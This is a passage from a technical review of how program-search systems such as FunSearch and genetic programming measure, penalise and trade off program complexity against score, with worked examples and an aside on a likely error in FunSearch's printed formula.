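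How much these results matter depends on which human measurements one trusts. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, had five senior engineers rank eight Java methods by difficulty over three rounds, with anonymous feedback between rounds. The researchers then compared this ranking with 44 students' results on the same methods. The time students needed to predict a method's output had a correlation of 0.86 with the experts' ranking. For reading time, the correlation was only 0.50. For accuracy on questions about syntax, such as whether a condition uses a certain variable, it was −0.37, whereas a good measure would have had a positive correlation.

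These figures are rough because they come from only eight methods, but they are a reason to give more weight to the 0.54 for time than to the −0.13 for correctness. They also slightly weaken the negative result of Scalabrino and colleagues, because that study timed reading, not output prediction. But Peitek and colleagues did time output prediction, and none of their four main measures predicted that time well.

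Other studies have found mixed results. *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability. A Study of Complexity Metrics* (2023) reports moderate, statistically significant correlations between both path-based measures and how hard developers thought a class was to understand. Hao, Hijazi and colleagues (2023), in *On the accuracy of code complexity metrics*, recorded the brain waves of 27 programmers as they read code, and found that cyclomatic and cognitive complexity deviated considerably from the programmers' measured mental load. Perceived difficulty is weaker evidence than measured mental load, since developers may expect code with many branches to be hard.

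All the experiments also used code written by people who were not trying to lower the measure being tested, so the correlations are likely to weaken once a search tries to minimise it. Line count, for example, may predict difficulty among ordinary programs because long programs usually do more, but a search can cut lines without making the program do any less. For a search that needs a measure it can compute quickly, counting tokens or syntax-tree nodes looks like the safest choice. Both counts track size, which has some support from the scanner study, and shortening names or joining lines does not lower them.

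### Measures learned from people and from language models

Researchers can build a measure of how hard a formula is to understand by surveying people and fitting the measure to their answers. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, using an online survey in which 334 people gave 2,672 answers. Each person answered eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. Half the questions asked for a formula's output or its graph, and half asked about its behaviour, such as whether it stays bounded as one variable changes. People also rated their confidence in each answer.

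The researchers grouped formulas with the same features and scored each group by the share of correct answers multiplied by the average confidence. They then fitted a linear model to the 73 groups that had at least ten answers:

interpretability (%) = 79.1 − 0.2s − 0.5p − 3.4f − 4.5c

Here s is the number of nodes in the expression, p is the number of operations, f is the number of operations other than basic arithmetic (such as sines, roots and powers), and c is the number of times one of these non-arithmetic operations applies directly to the result of another. The expression `a*b + a*b` has seven nodes and three operations, so it scores 79.1 − 1.4 − 1.5 = 76.2. `sin(a)` has two nodes but scores 74.8, and `cos(sin(a))` scores 66.2. The model therefore predicts that `a*b + a*b` is the easiest of the three to interpret, whereas a node count would rank it as the most complex.

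The model explained about 55% of the variation in groups held out from the fitting. Virgolin and colleagues then ran two versions of a genetic programming search for accurate and simple formulas, one measuring simplicity with the model and the other by size alone. Near the accurate end of the trade-off, the version with the model did better on unseen data for 9 of 12 datasets. Its formulas were often longer but contained fewer nested functions. The researchers themselves judged these formulas to be at least as easy to interpret, but did not test this with a new group of readers. The survey used random formulas with no subject matter, so the weights may not carry over to an equation whose terms a physicist would recognise, let alone to programs with loops.

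The language model already used in program search could also judge how simple a program is. One possible measure is perplexity, which reflects how unlikely each token is under the model, given the code before it. Earlier work had linked surprising tokens to moments of confusion in readers. Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026), in *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, tested whether perplexity also predicts how hard whole pieces of code are to understand. The correlation between perplexity and difficulty was 0.18 on the 50 methods from Scalabrino and colleagues and 0.26 on 20 Python and JavaScript functions. Neither was statistically significant. They also examined 171 changes that reviewers had requested to make code easier to understand, and the old version had the higher perplexity in only 47% of cases, no better than chance. One problem is that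 names, literals and even punctuation can cause large spikes that dominate the average. The results also changed from one language model to another.

Models trained on human behaviour may do better. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur, a version of the Llama 3.1 language model fine-tuned on data from 160 psychology experiments. On nine earlier studies of code comprehension, Centaur matched the pattern of people's answers more closely than the original Llama did. The researchers did not turn Centaur's predictions into a complexity score, but a search could in principle use such a model to predict how many readers would get a program's output right.

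Watching people read code gives a much closer match to mental effort. In *NRevisit*, Hao, Durães and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 35 programmers reading four Java programs and counted how often each person's gaze returned to a region of the code. The counts correlated at 0.91 to 0.99 with mental load measured by brain waves. Because a person has to read every program, this method could help compare a few finalists but not the thousands of candidates a search produces.

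## Preferring the shorter of equally good programs

The mildest way to use a complexity measure is to break ties. The search ranks programs by score and compares lengths only when scores are equal, so a shorter program never displaces a higher-scoring one. FunSearch does this when it picks programs for its prompts, and researchers in genetic programming had published a stricter version two decades earlier. Some archives go further and keep places for short programs even when they score worse.

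### How FunSearch uses length

FunSearch compares lengths only within a cluster, a group of programs on the same island with identical scores on every test input. Suppose three packing rules each pack three test sequences. Rules P and Q both use 50, 52 and 49 bins, while rule R uses 51, 51 and 49. All three use 151 bins in total, but only P and Q share a cluster, so FunSearch never compares R's length with theirs.

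For each place in the prompt, the system draws a cluster by score alone, then draws a program from that cluster. In the cap set problem, the score is the number of points in the set, and the temperature T in the cluster formula never exceeds 0.1. A cluster that scores one point higher than another is therefore at least e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to be drawn. The code that Romera-Paredes and colleagues released can draw the same cluster for both places, so in such a problem the top cluster usually supplies both programs.

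Length matters only in the draw within a cluster. If L is a program's length in characters, the released code makes its probability proportional to

exp(−(L − L_min) / L_max)

where L_min and L_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the cluster. In other words, the code subtracts the shortest length, divides by the longest, and applies a softmax to the negatives of the results. A softmax takes the exponential of each number and divides it by the total, so that the results add up to 1. For a cluster with programs of 300, 600 and 1,200 characters, the steps are:

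| Length | Scaled length | Exponential of its negative | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 600 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 1,200 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

The average length of a drawn program is about 590 characters, compared with 700 if all three were equally likely.

This preference is weak. The scaled length is always below 1, so the shortest program is never more than e (about 2.7) times as likely to be chosen as the longest. Long programs can also outnumber short ones. If a cluster holds one program of 300 characters and twenty of 1,200, the short one is chosen less than 10% of the time. A single very long program weakens the preference among the rest, because it raises the divisor. In a cluster of two programs with 300 and 600 characters, the shorter is 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as the other, but adding a program of 3,000 characters reduces that ratio to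 1.11.

The softmax has its own temperature, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues set to 1. Lowering it to 0.1 would give the 300-character program in the table a probability of 0.92. The search would then nearly always choose the shortest program and keep showing the language model the same code, whereas a temperature of 1 preserves some variety.

The code counts characters, so it also penalises comments and descriptive names. For the packing rule in the previous section, the formula makes the dense 49-character version almost twice as likely as the readable 142-character one.

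The preference affects only what appears in the model's prompts. FunSearch does not delete programs for being long, and it ignores length when it restarts an island. If several programs tie for best on the surviving island, the restarted island receives the oldest. The released code replaces its record of an island's best program only when a new one scores strictly higher, so the recorded program is the first to reach the top score. Anyone who wants a shorter one has to look through the top cluster.

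### The printed formula

The supplement to Romera-Paredes and colleagues' paper gives the same rule as pseudocode, but taken literally, the pseudocode favours longer programs. It starts from the negative lengths, which are −300, −600 and −1,200 in the example. It subtracts the smallest of these, −1,200, to get 900, 600 and 0, then divides by the largest negative length, −300. The negative divisor reverses the order and gives −3, −2 and 0, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84.

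The longest program is now about 20 times as likely as the shortest, and the average length of a drawn program rises to about 1,090 characters. The limit of 2.7 no longer applies, so with lengths of 100 and 1,000, the longer program would be about 8,000 times as likely as the shorter.

The paper's Methods section prints the same formula directly after stating that the system favours shorter programs, and the pseudocode's title also describes this preference. The formula is almost certainly a mistake. Dividing by the longest length, 1,200, instead of −300 would give 0.75, 0.5 and 0, which produce exactly the probabilities of the released code. However, the released code is a simplified, single-threaded version of the system, so the original experiments may have used a different formula. Anyone who rebuilds FunSearch from the paper alone should correct the printed formula, because it would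 consistently favour longer programs in what the model is shown.

### Always choosing the smaller program

Genetic programming systems often pick a parent by tournament, drawing a few programs at random and keeping the one with the best score. *Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure* (Luke and Panait, 2002) added a rule that the smallest program wins if several tie for the best score. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

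If all three programs from the FunSearch example were in the same tournament, the one with 300 characters would win every time, rather than 44% of the time. More programs also count as tied when each has only one overall score. Rules P, Q and R all use 151 bins, so they would tie, even though R packs two of the sequences differently.

The method uses only the order of the scores, so nobody has to decide how many points a line of code is worth, as they must with a penalty. In two experiments, Luke and Panait found that it made trees smaller while keeping scores good, particularly when combined with a limit on tree depth.

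*Lexi2* (2022) applies the same idea to lexicase selection, which goes through the test cases in random order and at each one keeps only the programs that do best on it. If several programs survive every case, ordinary lexicase selection picks one at random, whereas Lexi2 considers their size. These programs must have the same score on every case, so they would also share a cluster in FunSearch.

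Breaking ties by length cannot lower the score on the tests, but it can change how well the chosen program does on other inputs. Two packing rules that use the same number of bins on every test sequence may put items in different bins, and the shorter rule may do worse on new sequences. The risk is smaller when the system compares scores test by test, because two rules that behave differently are less likely to tie on every test than on a combined score.

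### When scores almost never tie

A tie-breaker matters only when programs tie, and how often they do depends on the score. Cap set sizes are whole numbers, so many programs tie. Bin packing scores are percentages, but they are calculated from whole numbers of bins. In the evaluator of Peng and colleagues, 100 sequences of 120 items need roughly 5,000 bins, so one bin more or less changes the excess by about 0.02 percentage points. Only about 60 different scores fit between best fit's 6.553% and the 5.392% of the agent's first submission, so two programs can easily get the same score.

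In the Heilbronn problem, by contrast, the score is the area of the smallest triangle, which can take any value in a range. Changing a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988 will usually move the points slightly and change the score by a tiny amount. FunSearch's code groups programs only if their scores are exactly equal, so almost every program would be in a cluster of its own. When a cluster contains only one program, FunSearch always selects that program from it, whatever its length.

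Even rounding errors can give different scores to programs that do the same thing. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.6. Scores based on running time are a bigger problem, because the same program rarely takes exactly the same time twice.

Treating nearly equal scores as ties can gradually lower the quality of the programs a search keeps. Suppose a search replaces a packing rule whenever it finds a shorter one that scores within 0.1 percentage points of it. Ten replacements in a row could then lower the score by a full point, although each lowers it by at most 0.1. Rounding every score to a fixed grid prevents this, because the search never accepts a program with a lower rounded score.

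Luke and Panait's remedy was to sort the population by score and divide it into buckets. Programs in the same bucket count as tied, so the smaller one wins. Take the four invented packing rules from earlier: A (3 lines, 5.8% excess bins), B (9 lines, 5.3%), C (14 lines, 5.5%) and D (60 lines, 4.1%). No two have the same score, so plain lexicographic selection ranks them D, B, C, A and ignores their length. With two buckets, D and B fall in the better one and C and A in the worse one. B now beats D because it is shorter, although its excess is 1.2 percentage points higher. Unlike plain lexicographic selection, bucketing can therefore give up some score for a shorter program, and the number of buckets sets how much.

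No single number of buckets seems to suit every problem. The developers of ECJ, a software library for evolutionary search, report that 100 worked well for steering an artificial ant, 250 for two logic problems and 25 for symbolic regression. The type of score may explain part of the difference. One of the logic problems, 5-bit parity, has 32 test cases and at most 33 possible scores, so many programs already tie and narrow buckets are enough. Symbolic regression measures a formula's error as a real number, so few programs tie unless the buckets are wide.

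### Archives with a place for each length

A MAP-Elites archive with program length as one axis keeps the best program in each range of lengths, so a short program can stay in the archive without tying a longer one on score. Peng and colleagues divide each axis into ten equal bins. If the bins cover 1 to 60 lines, six lines each, the four packing rules fall into different cells and the archive keeps them all, even C, which is longer than B and packs worse. The archive therefore holds more than the Pareto front, and someone choosing a final program should first discard entries like C.

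Length does not affect which program a cell keeps. A six-line rule with 5.7% excess would replace the three-line rule A, which has 5.8%. A shorter program that only matches the current program's score does not replace it. Breaking ties by length would be a simple improvement.

The archive protects short programs from deletion but does little to spread them. When islands exchange programs in the system of Peng and colleagues, only the highest-scoring entries from the neighbouring grids move, so a short program with a modest score tends to stay where it is. At the end of the run, the system returns the highest-scoring program, so the short alternatives help only if someone looks for them in the archive.

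Length is also only one possible axis, and users can replace it. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to evolve Python programs that generate quantum error-correcting codes, which protect the data in a quantum computer. In most runs, one axis was the number of grid sizes for which a program found codes that store at least eight logical qubits, and the other was the total number of such codes. One run used the number of terms in the polynomials that define a code, which measures the complexity of the generated quantum code rather than of the program. None of these axes preserves programs for being short, and the model's typical edits included adding new branches.

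### Evidence that the preference helps

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested FunSearch without several of its parts, including the islands and the second program in the prompt, but they never switched off the length preference. In their bin packing and scheduling tests, Peng and colleagues gave every system the same archive features, so those results can't isolate the effect of a length axis. Their symbolic regression tests also included systems that work quite differently, so any gap in results could have many causes. Any published test that removes either rule from an LLM-guided search is hard to find. Luke and Panait's experiments are not a substitute, because they involved blind edits to program trees. A language model may write shorter code after seeing short examples, but how much shorter, and how much the score would fall, are open questions.

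Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that a bias toward concise programs is key to FunSearch's success on large problems, citing a set of more than 200,000 vectors that a program of only a few lines can generate. But this example compares a program with a list of numbers, and any search over programs has that advantage, whether or not it prefers shorter ones. The preference makes a shorter program at most 2.7 times as likely as an equally good longer one to be chosen as a prompt example, which is unlikely to account for much of FunSearch's success.

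One episode from the cap set work suggests that the shorter of two equally good programs may not be the easier one to understand. FunSearch had found a 12-line priority function that built a set of 792 vectors, each with twelve coordinates. A greedy procedure added vectors in order of priority and skipped any that broke the rules. The researchers suspected that the function would be easier to interpret if it relied less on this skipping, so they continued the search with a score that subtracted a millionth of a point for every skipped vector with a higher priority than some vector in the set. Only 531,441 vectors exist, so the total penalty was always less than one point and could not make a smaller set outscore a larger one. It only broke ties between functions that built sets of the same size, and it did so by counting skipped vectors, not by comparing program length.

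The search produced a 23-line function that built a set of the same size. Although it was almost twice as long, its code showed more clearly that it treated the coordinates in four groups of three. This pattern led the researchers to the symmetry and then to their best bound. FunSearch usually prefers shorter programs, so it would have favoured the 12-line version.

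## Making complexity part of the score

A tie-breaker never picks a shorter program that scores slightly worse, even if it is a quarter of the length. To accept a slightly lower score for a much shorter program, a search has to weigh score against complexity. It can subtract a complexity penalty from each score, reject programs above a certain size, or treat simplicity as a second objective and leave the choice between programs until the end.

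### Subtracting a penalty

The usual penalty is proportional to length:

penalised score = score − λ × length

The weight λ (lambda) is how much a longer program must improve the score per extra token to win. Suppose one program scores 0.95 with 400 tokens and another scores 0.94 with 100. The longer program gains 0.01 for 300 extra tokens, so the winner changes at λ = 0.01/300, or about 0.000033 per token. The longer program wins at λ = 0.00002, where the penalised scores are 0.942 and 0.938, but loses at λ = 0.00005, where they are 0.930 and 0.935.

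For the four invented packing rules, a lower excess is better, so the search adds the length penalty to the excess and looks for the lowest total. Going from rule A (3 lines, 5.8% excess) to rule B (9 lines, 5.3%) lowers the excess by 0.083 percentage points per extra line. Going from B to D (60 lines, 4.1%) lowers it by 0.024 per extra line. D has the lowest total at weights below 0.024, B between 0.024 and 0.083, and A above 0.083.

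Some reasonable compromises don't get the best score at any weight. A fifth rule, E, with 40 lines and 5.0% excess, would be on the Pareto front because it is shorter than D and packs better than B. But E would score better than B only if λ were below about 0.010, and better than D only if λ were above 0.045. No λ meets both conditions, so someone who wanted a rule of about 40 lines would never find E by adjusting the weight.

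When a program predicts data, information theory offers a natural weight for complexity. Under the minimum description length principle, the best program is the one that minimises the bits needed to write it down plus the bits needed to correct its errors. A line that takes 50 bits to write is therefore worth adding only if it saves at least 50 bits of corrections. The quality of a packing rule or a cap set isn't measured in bits, so people have to set λ by judgement or by trial and error.

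### Size caps

With a hard cap, the search rejects every program above a fixed size but does not penalise length below it. With a cap of 50 lines, the search would choose rule E, which no weight could make it do. However, it would also accept a 50-line program when a 10-line one would do almost as well.

In genetic programming, size caps tended to fill the population with programs just under the limit. Many systems kept a copy of the parent when an edit produced an oversized program, and parents near the limit produced oversized offspring most often, so the systems copied those parents most often. Giving oversized programs a score of zero avoids this. LLM-guided searches already discard programs that crash or time out, so they can discard oversized ones too. Each rejection still wastes a call to the language model, which is a good reason to mention the cap in the prompt.

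A common rule of thumb is to set the length limit 50% to 200% above the estimated size of the smallest program that could work, so an estimate of 10 lines gives a limit of 15 to 30. On an open problem, nobody knows the smallest workable size, and a tight limit can exclude useful programs. A 20-line limit would have ruled out the 23-line function that helped the FunSearch team see the symmetry in their cap set work.

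A softer variant, Tarpeian bloat control, gives a score of zero to a random share of the programs that are longer than average. The system never runs those programs, so the method also saves evaluation time. A larger share discourages length more strongly.

### Why one weight rarely suits a whole run

If λ is too small, programs keep growing, and if it is too large, the search settles on tiny programs that do nothing useful. On a score that runs from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.01 per token subtracts a full point from a 100-token program, so an empty program with a score of zero would do at least as well. For cap sets, where the score is a number of vectors and can reach the hundreds, the same weight would have little effect. A weight that works for one problem therefore may not work for another.

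The right weight also changes during a run. *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013) notes that it is hard to stop size from dominating the score late in a search. Early on, a good edit might raise the score by 0.1, which at λ = 0.0001 offsets the penalty for 1,000 extra tokens. Later, when most improvements are around 0.001, each offsets the penalty for only 10. A fixed weight therefore barely limits size while programs are growing fastest, then blocks nearly every addition once progress depends on small refinements.

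Another difficulty is that scores are often not proportional to what people care about. In the bin packing evaluator of Peng and colleagues, the score is 1/(1 + e), where e is the excess as a fraction. Cutting the excess from 100% to 99% raises the score by 0.0025, while cutting it from 1% to zero raises it by 0.0099. With a penalty of λ = 0.0001 per token, the same one-point reduction offsets 25 extra tokens in a very bad rule and 99 in a nearly perfect one, a difference that whoever chose the weight probably didn't intend.

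### Recalculating the weight as the search goes on

*Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* (Poli and McPhee, 2008) replaced the fixed weight with one that the system recalculates every generation, the step in which new programs replace the old population. The method starts from an equation for how average program size changes.

Suppose the system chooses parents with probability proportional to their scores, and suppose its edits leave size unchanged on average. Ordinary crossover meets the second condition, because a branch that one program gains is a branch that another loses. The expected average length in the next generation is then the average of the current lengths weighted by score. Write ℓ for length, f for score, and a bar for an average over the population. The weighted average is

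average of (ℓ × f) / f̄

By the definition of covariance, the average of ℓ × f equals Cov(ℓ, f) + ℓ̄ × f̄. Dividing by f̄ and subtracting the current average length ℓ̄ leaves

expected change in average length = Cov(ℓ, f) / f̄

Average program length therefore grows when longer programs tend to score higher, and shrinks when shorter ones do. The equation is a form of Price's theorem, a result from evolutionary biology about how selection changes the average of a trait.

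Now let the system select on the penalised score f − cℓ instead, where c plays the role of λ. The covariance of length with the penalised score is Cov(ℓ, f) − c × Var(ℓ). The average length holds steady when this is zero, so

c = Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ)

This is also the slope of the straight line that best predicts score from length. The penalty removes any advantage predicted by length, so a long program is favoured only if it scores better than the line predicts for its length.

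Three programs are enough to check the result.

| Length | Score | Share of offspring without penalty | Penalised score (c = 0.0005) | Share of offspring with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 28% | 0.45 | 30% |
| 200 | 0.7 | 39% | 0.60 | 40% |
| 300 | 0.6 | 33% | 0.45 | 30% |

The average length is 200 tokens. Without the penalty, the expected average in the next generation is about 205.6, and with the penalty it is exactly 200. The 200-token program has the best score and still gets the most offspring.

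For a larger population, suppose the standard deviation is 100 tokens for length and 0.05 for score, and the correlation between them is 0.4. The covariance is 0.4 × 100 × 0.05 = 2 and the variance of length is 10,000, so c = 0.0002. A program that is 100 tokens longer than another must score 0.02 higher to have the same penalised score. With an average score of 0.8 and no penalty, programs would grow by 2/0.8 = 2.5 tokens per generation. If the standard deviation of scores later falls to 0.005, with the lengths and the correlation unchanged, c falls to 0.00002. Unlike a fixed weight, c shrinks as improvements become smaller.

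In experiments, Poli and McPhee kept the average program size close to its target, even when they raised the target in some phases of a run and lowered it in others. In one set of runs on a logic problem, the target swung between 100 and 200 nodes over 500 generations.

Holding average program length steady can prevent programs from getting shorter. When shorter programs score better, as van Stein and colleagues found for the travelling salesperson problem, the covariance is negative and so is c. The formula then rewards length to stop the average from falling. In that case, someone who wants readable code would do better to set c to zero and let the programs shrink. The method also controls only the average, so the winning program may still be one of the longest.

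Language models break the assumption that edits leave size unchanged. If each edit adds d tokens on average, selection has to remove d tokens per generation to compensate, and the same algebra gives

c = (Cov(ℓ, f) + d × f̄) / (Var(ℓ) + d × ℓ̄)

If the average length is 300 tokens and edits add 20, the figures above give a weight of 18/16,000, or about 0.0011, more than five times the original. Even this weight is only approximate for most LLM-guided searches. FunSearch, for example, chooses clusters in proportion to exp(s/T) rather than the score s itself, and it adds programs to a growing store instead of replacing a whole generation. The basic idea of measuring how length and score are related among recent programs, and updating the weight accordingly, carries over more easily than the exact formula.

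### Penalising what a program leaves to the procedure around it

A penalty can also depend on how a program behaves, not on how long its code is. The tie-breaking term that led FunSearch from a 12-line function to a 23-line one was of this kind. Let A be the set that the greedy procedure builds and |A| the number of vectors in it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues defined the score as

s(A) = |A| − 10⁻⁶ × (number of vectors outside A with a higher priority than some vector in A)

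Suppose six vectors have priorities 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 3, and the procedure accepts those with priorities 9, 7 and 5. The skipped vectors with priorities 8 and 6 lower the function's score because each ranks above an accepted vector, but the one with priority 3 does not. The score is 3 − 0.000002 = 2.999998.

If the count is zero, the set is just the vectors with the highest priorities, so the function alone describes it, but with a high count a reader also has to work through the greedy procedure to find out what is in the set.

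The difference between the two functions fits this reasoning. The 12-line function tests single coordinates and pairs of coordinates four places apart. The 23-line function keeps those tests and adds five more, each using three coordinates four places apart, such as 0, 4 and 8, which make up one of the four groups. Romera-Paredes and colleagues could then see that every test uses coordinates from only one group, and that a coordinate's position matters only through its remainder after division by four. Rotating the coordinates within a group therefore leaves a vector's priority unchanged. They still had to check the set itself, because skipping vectors could have broken its symmetry.

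Since both functions build sets of the same size, the 12-line one would have scored higher with even a tiny penalty on length. The 23-line function also has more branches and more unexplained constants, including 6.3 and 2.2, so it would do worse on most other measures computed from the text too.

This is a single case, and the only evidence that the longer function is clearer is the researchers' judgement. They had already begun to notice patterns in the shorter function, so some of the insight may have come from further study. The measure also suits only one kind of problem. In bin packing, the procedure puts every item into the bin with the highest priority and never skips one, so the count would be zero for every rule. For other problems, people would have to work out what makes a program hard to interpret and find a way to count it.

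### Complexity as a second objective

A search can keep score and complexity separate instead of combining them into one number. It can treat score and size as equal objectives and maintain a population in which no program beats another on both. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) calls this Pareto parsimony pressure, in contrast to lexicographic pressure.

Nobody has to choose a weight before the search, and compromises like rule E are kept. People can look at the list of programs and decide how much performance to give up for a simpler one. If they change their minds, they can choose again from the same list, whereas a new λ would require a new search.

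The main drawback is that the search also keeps useless programs. An empty program is the shortest possible, so no other program can beat it on both length and score, and it stays on the front however badly it scores. Model calls used to improve programs near that end of the front leave fewer for the useful ones.

### The simplest program close to the best

Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict a player's next move in rock-paper-scissors, with complexity as a second objective. Their data include 129,087 choices by 411 people and 90,000 by each of four language models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and GPT OSS 120B. The opponents were 15 simple bots whose patterns an attentive player could exploit.

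The measure of fit was normalised likelihood, which is roughly the probability that a program gives to the move the player made. AlphaEvolve started from a program that gives all three moves equal probability, which scores 1/3. For each new program, the evaluator fitted up to ten parameters to part of the games and tested the predictions on the rest. AlphaEvolve searched for programs with higher likelihood and lower Halstead effort, the complexity measure based on counts of operators and operands.

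Many of the resulting programs fitted almost equally well but differed in complexity. Wang and colleagues therefore used a rule they call "simplest-but-best". They found the highest likelihood on games held back from the search, kept the programs on the Pareto front within 0.005 of it, and picked the one with the lowest Halstead effort. A similar rule with a tolerance of one percentage point would keep packing rules D and E and choose E.

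The tolerance is small compared with what the programs achieve. The chosen program for Gemini 2.5 Flash has a likelihood of 0.491, so the best program for that model must have scored below 0.496. Random guessing scores 0.333, so choosing the simpler program lost at most about 3% of the improvement over guessing. The best-fitting programs matched or beat a recurrent neural network, a flexible model that is very hard to interpret, on all five datasets. The reduction in complexity is harder to judge because the study plots the Halstead efforts without listing their values.

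The chosen programs are not short. The one for human players has about 55 lines and the one for GPT-5.1 about 130, including some comments. The GPT-5.1 program writes out the same table of payoffs twice and defines a function for updating its counts that it never calls. Deleting that function would shorten the code without changing its predictions, but the search either didn't find the deletion or didn't keep it. Halstead effort may do little to reward such a deletion, because part of the measure rises with the average number of times each operand appears, and deleting names that appear only once or twice can raise that average.

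Even so, the researchers could compare the programs to form a hypothesis about how the players differ. All five programs learn which moves have worked and track the opponent's habits, but some track those habits in more detail than others.

| Player | What the chosen program records about the opponent | Values stored |
|---|---|---|
| People | How often it plays each move | 3 |
| GPT OSS 120B | How often it plays each move | 3 |
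| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | How often each move follows each previous move | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | How often each move follows each pair of previous moves | 27 |

The Gemini models and GPT-5.1 also won more often than people did, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' more detailed records of the opponent explain the difference. The records can't fully explain it, because GPT OSS 120B performed worse than people although its program stores a record of the same size. Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses that fit the data, not as proven accounts of how the players decide.

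The selection rule could affect this conclusion. If people do keep track of what follows each move, but adding this to the program would raise the likelihood by only 0.004, the rule may discard it and make people look simpler than they are. Repeating the comparison with several tolerances would show whether the differences in the table depend on the tolerance chosen. The program chosen for people predicted the language models' moves significantly worse than the models' own programs did, and the reverse was also true. This is independent evidence that people and the models behave differently, but it doesn't show that the size of the record is the reason.

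Wang and colleagues report that optimising Halstead effort made the programs more interpretable, but they give no measurements or reader tests to support this. In their prompt, they also told the language model that other scientists should be able to understand the code, and asked for descriptive names and one computational step per line. So some of the clarity may come from those instructions.

### Charging for parameters instead of code

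The method builds on *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, in which Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used FunSearch to write programs that predict choices. Wang and colleagues describe that earlier search as optimising mainly for fit. It allowed each program at most ten parameters, a cap that the rock-paper-scissors study kept, but it didn't limit the amount of code. Comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of the Halstead objective, because they also differ in their data and search system.

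Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, took account of both fit and simplicity by using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC is a weighted penalty whose weight comes from statistical theory:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

As before, k is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of data points. L is the likelihood of all the data together, and lower scores are better. An extra parameter improves the score if it raises ln(L) by more than ln(n)/2. The penalty doesn't depend on the rest of the code, so a long program with three parameters is penalised less than a short one with four.

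The BIC also allows far more complexity than the simplest-but-best rule. Half of the Gemini 2.5 Flash games together contain about 45,000 moves, so an extra parameter has to raise ln(L) by about 5.4. If the normalised likelihood is the geometric mean of the probabilities for each move, an increase from 0.491 to 0.49106 would justify one extra parameter. An improvement of 0.005 would then justify about 85, whereas under the simplest-but-best rule any reduction in Halstead effort outweighs that improvement.

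The gap arises because only the BIC depends on the amount of data. With enough data, a program chosen by the BIC keeps any detail that is very unlikely to be a fluke, however little it improves the predictions. Using a fixed tolerance removes details that are real but make little difference, regardless of the amount of data. A fixed tolerance therefore suits someone who wants to understand a program's main strategy, as long as they remember that a missing detail may still be true of the players.

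## Choosing equations by accuracy and complexity in symbolic regression

Symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits data, is the field where researchers have worked longest on trading accuracy against simplicity. A search usually produces a list of formulas, from a single constant to long expressions that fit slightly better, and someone has to choose one. Scientists often hope the chosen formula is the law behind the data and will hold under conditions nobody has measured, so a wrong choice can do more harm than losing a few percentage points of accuracy.

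### From formulas to a front

A search program stores a formula as a tree. Operations sit at the branching points, and variables and constants sit at the tips. The formula 2.5x + sin(x) looks like this:

```
        +
      /   \
     *     sin
    / \     |
  2.5  x    x
```

The usual complexity measure is the number of nodes, which is six here. PySR, a widely used open-source tool, counts this way by default, and its *Features and Options* explains how to give nodes different weights. Someone who finds sines hard to interpret could count each one as 3, raising the total to 8. Users can also forbid certain nestings, such as a cosine inside a sine, according to PySR's *API Reference*. This fits the survey by Virgolin and colleagues, in which nested functions made formulas harder to interpret.

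Equivalent formulas can have different node counts, so it helps to simplify them before counting. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) made only trivial simplifications because the standard tool is unreliable and can make a formula longer.

Unlike a node count, a bit count depends on the number of available symbols, as Halstead volume does, and on the value of the constant. With 8 symbols, each node takes 3 bits and the tree above takes 18, while with 16 symbols the tree would take 24. Storing the constant's value takes additional bits, more for 2.4837 than for 2.5.

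Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson made the accuracy-complexity front well known with *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009). They tracked the motion of pendulums and oscillating masses and used genetic programming to look for quantities that stay constant during the motion, such as energy. Their program returned a short list of formulas on the Pareto front of accuracy and simplicity. Accuracy tended to jump at a certain formula length and then level off, and they looked for the physical law at the jump.

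Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark introduced AI Feynman in 2020. The program first looks for structure that makes the problem smaller. If the data show that the output depends only on the difference between two variables, for example, it replaces both with a single variable. A second version added a Pareto front and measured both complexity and error in bits.

PySR, by Miles Cranmer, evolves several populations of expression trees and fits their constants numerically. It keeps a table of the most accurate formula so far at each complexity, up to 30 by default. This table resembles a MAP-Elites archive with length as its axis. A formula reaches the Pareto front only if its loss, normally the mean squared error, is lower than that of every simpler formula.

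By default, PySR's penalty for complexity is zero. Instead, the search measures how common each level of complexity is among its current formulas and makes formulas at the more common levels less likely to be selected. This spreads the search over short and long formulas without requiring the user to set a penalty weight.

### Rules for picking one formula

Suppose a search ends with five formulas on the front:

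| Complexity | Loss | PySR score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.04 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 0.39 | 0.004 |

PySR scores each formula by how much the natural logarithm of the loss falls per unit of added complexity:

score = ln(loss of the next simpler formula / loss of this one) / added complexity

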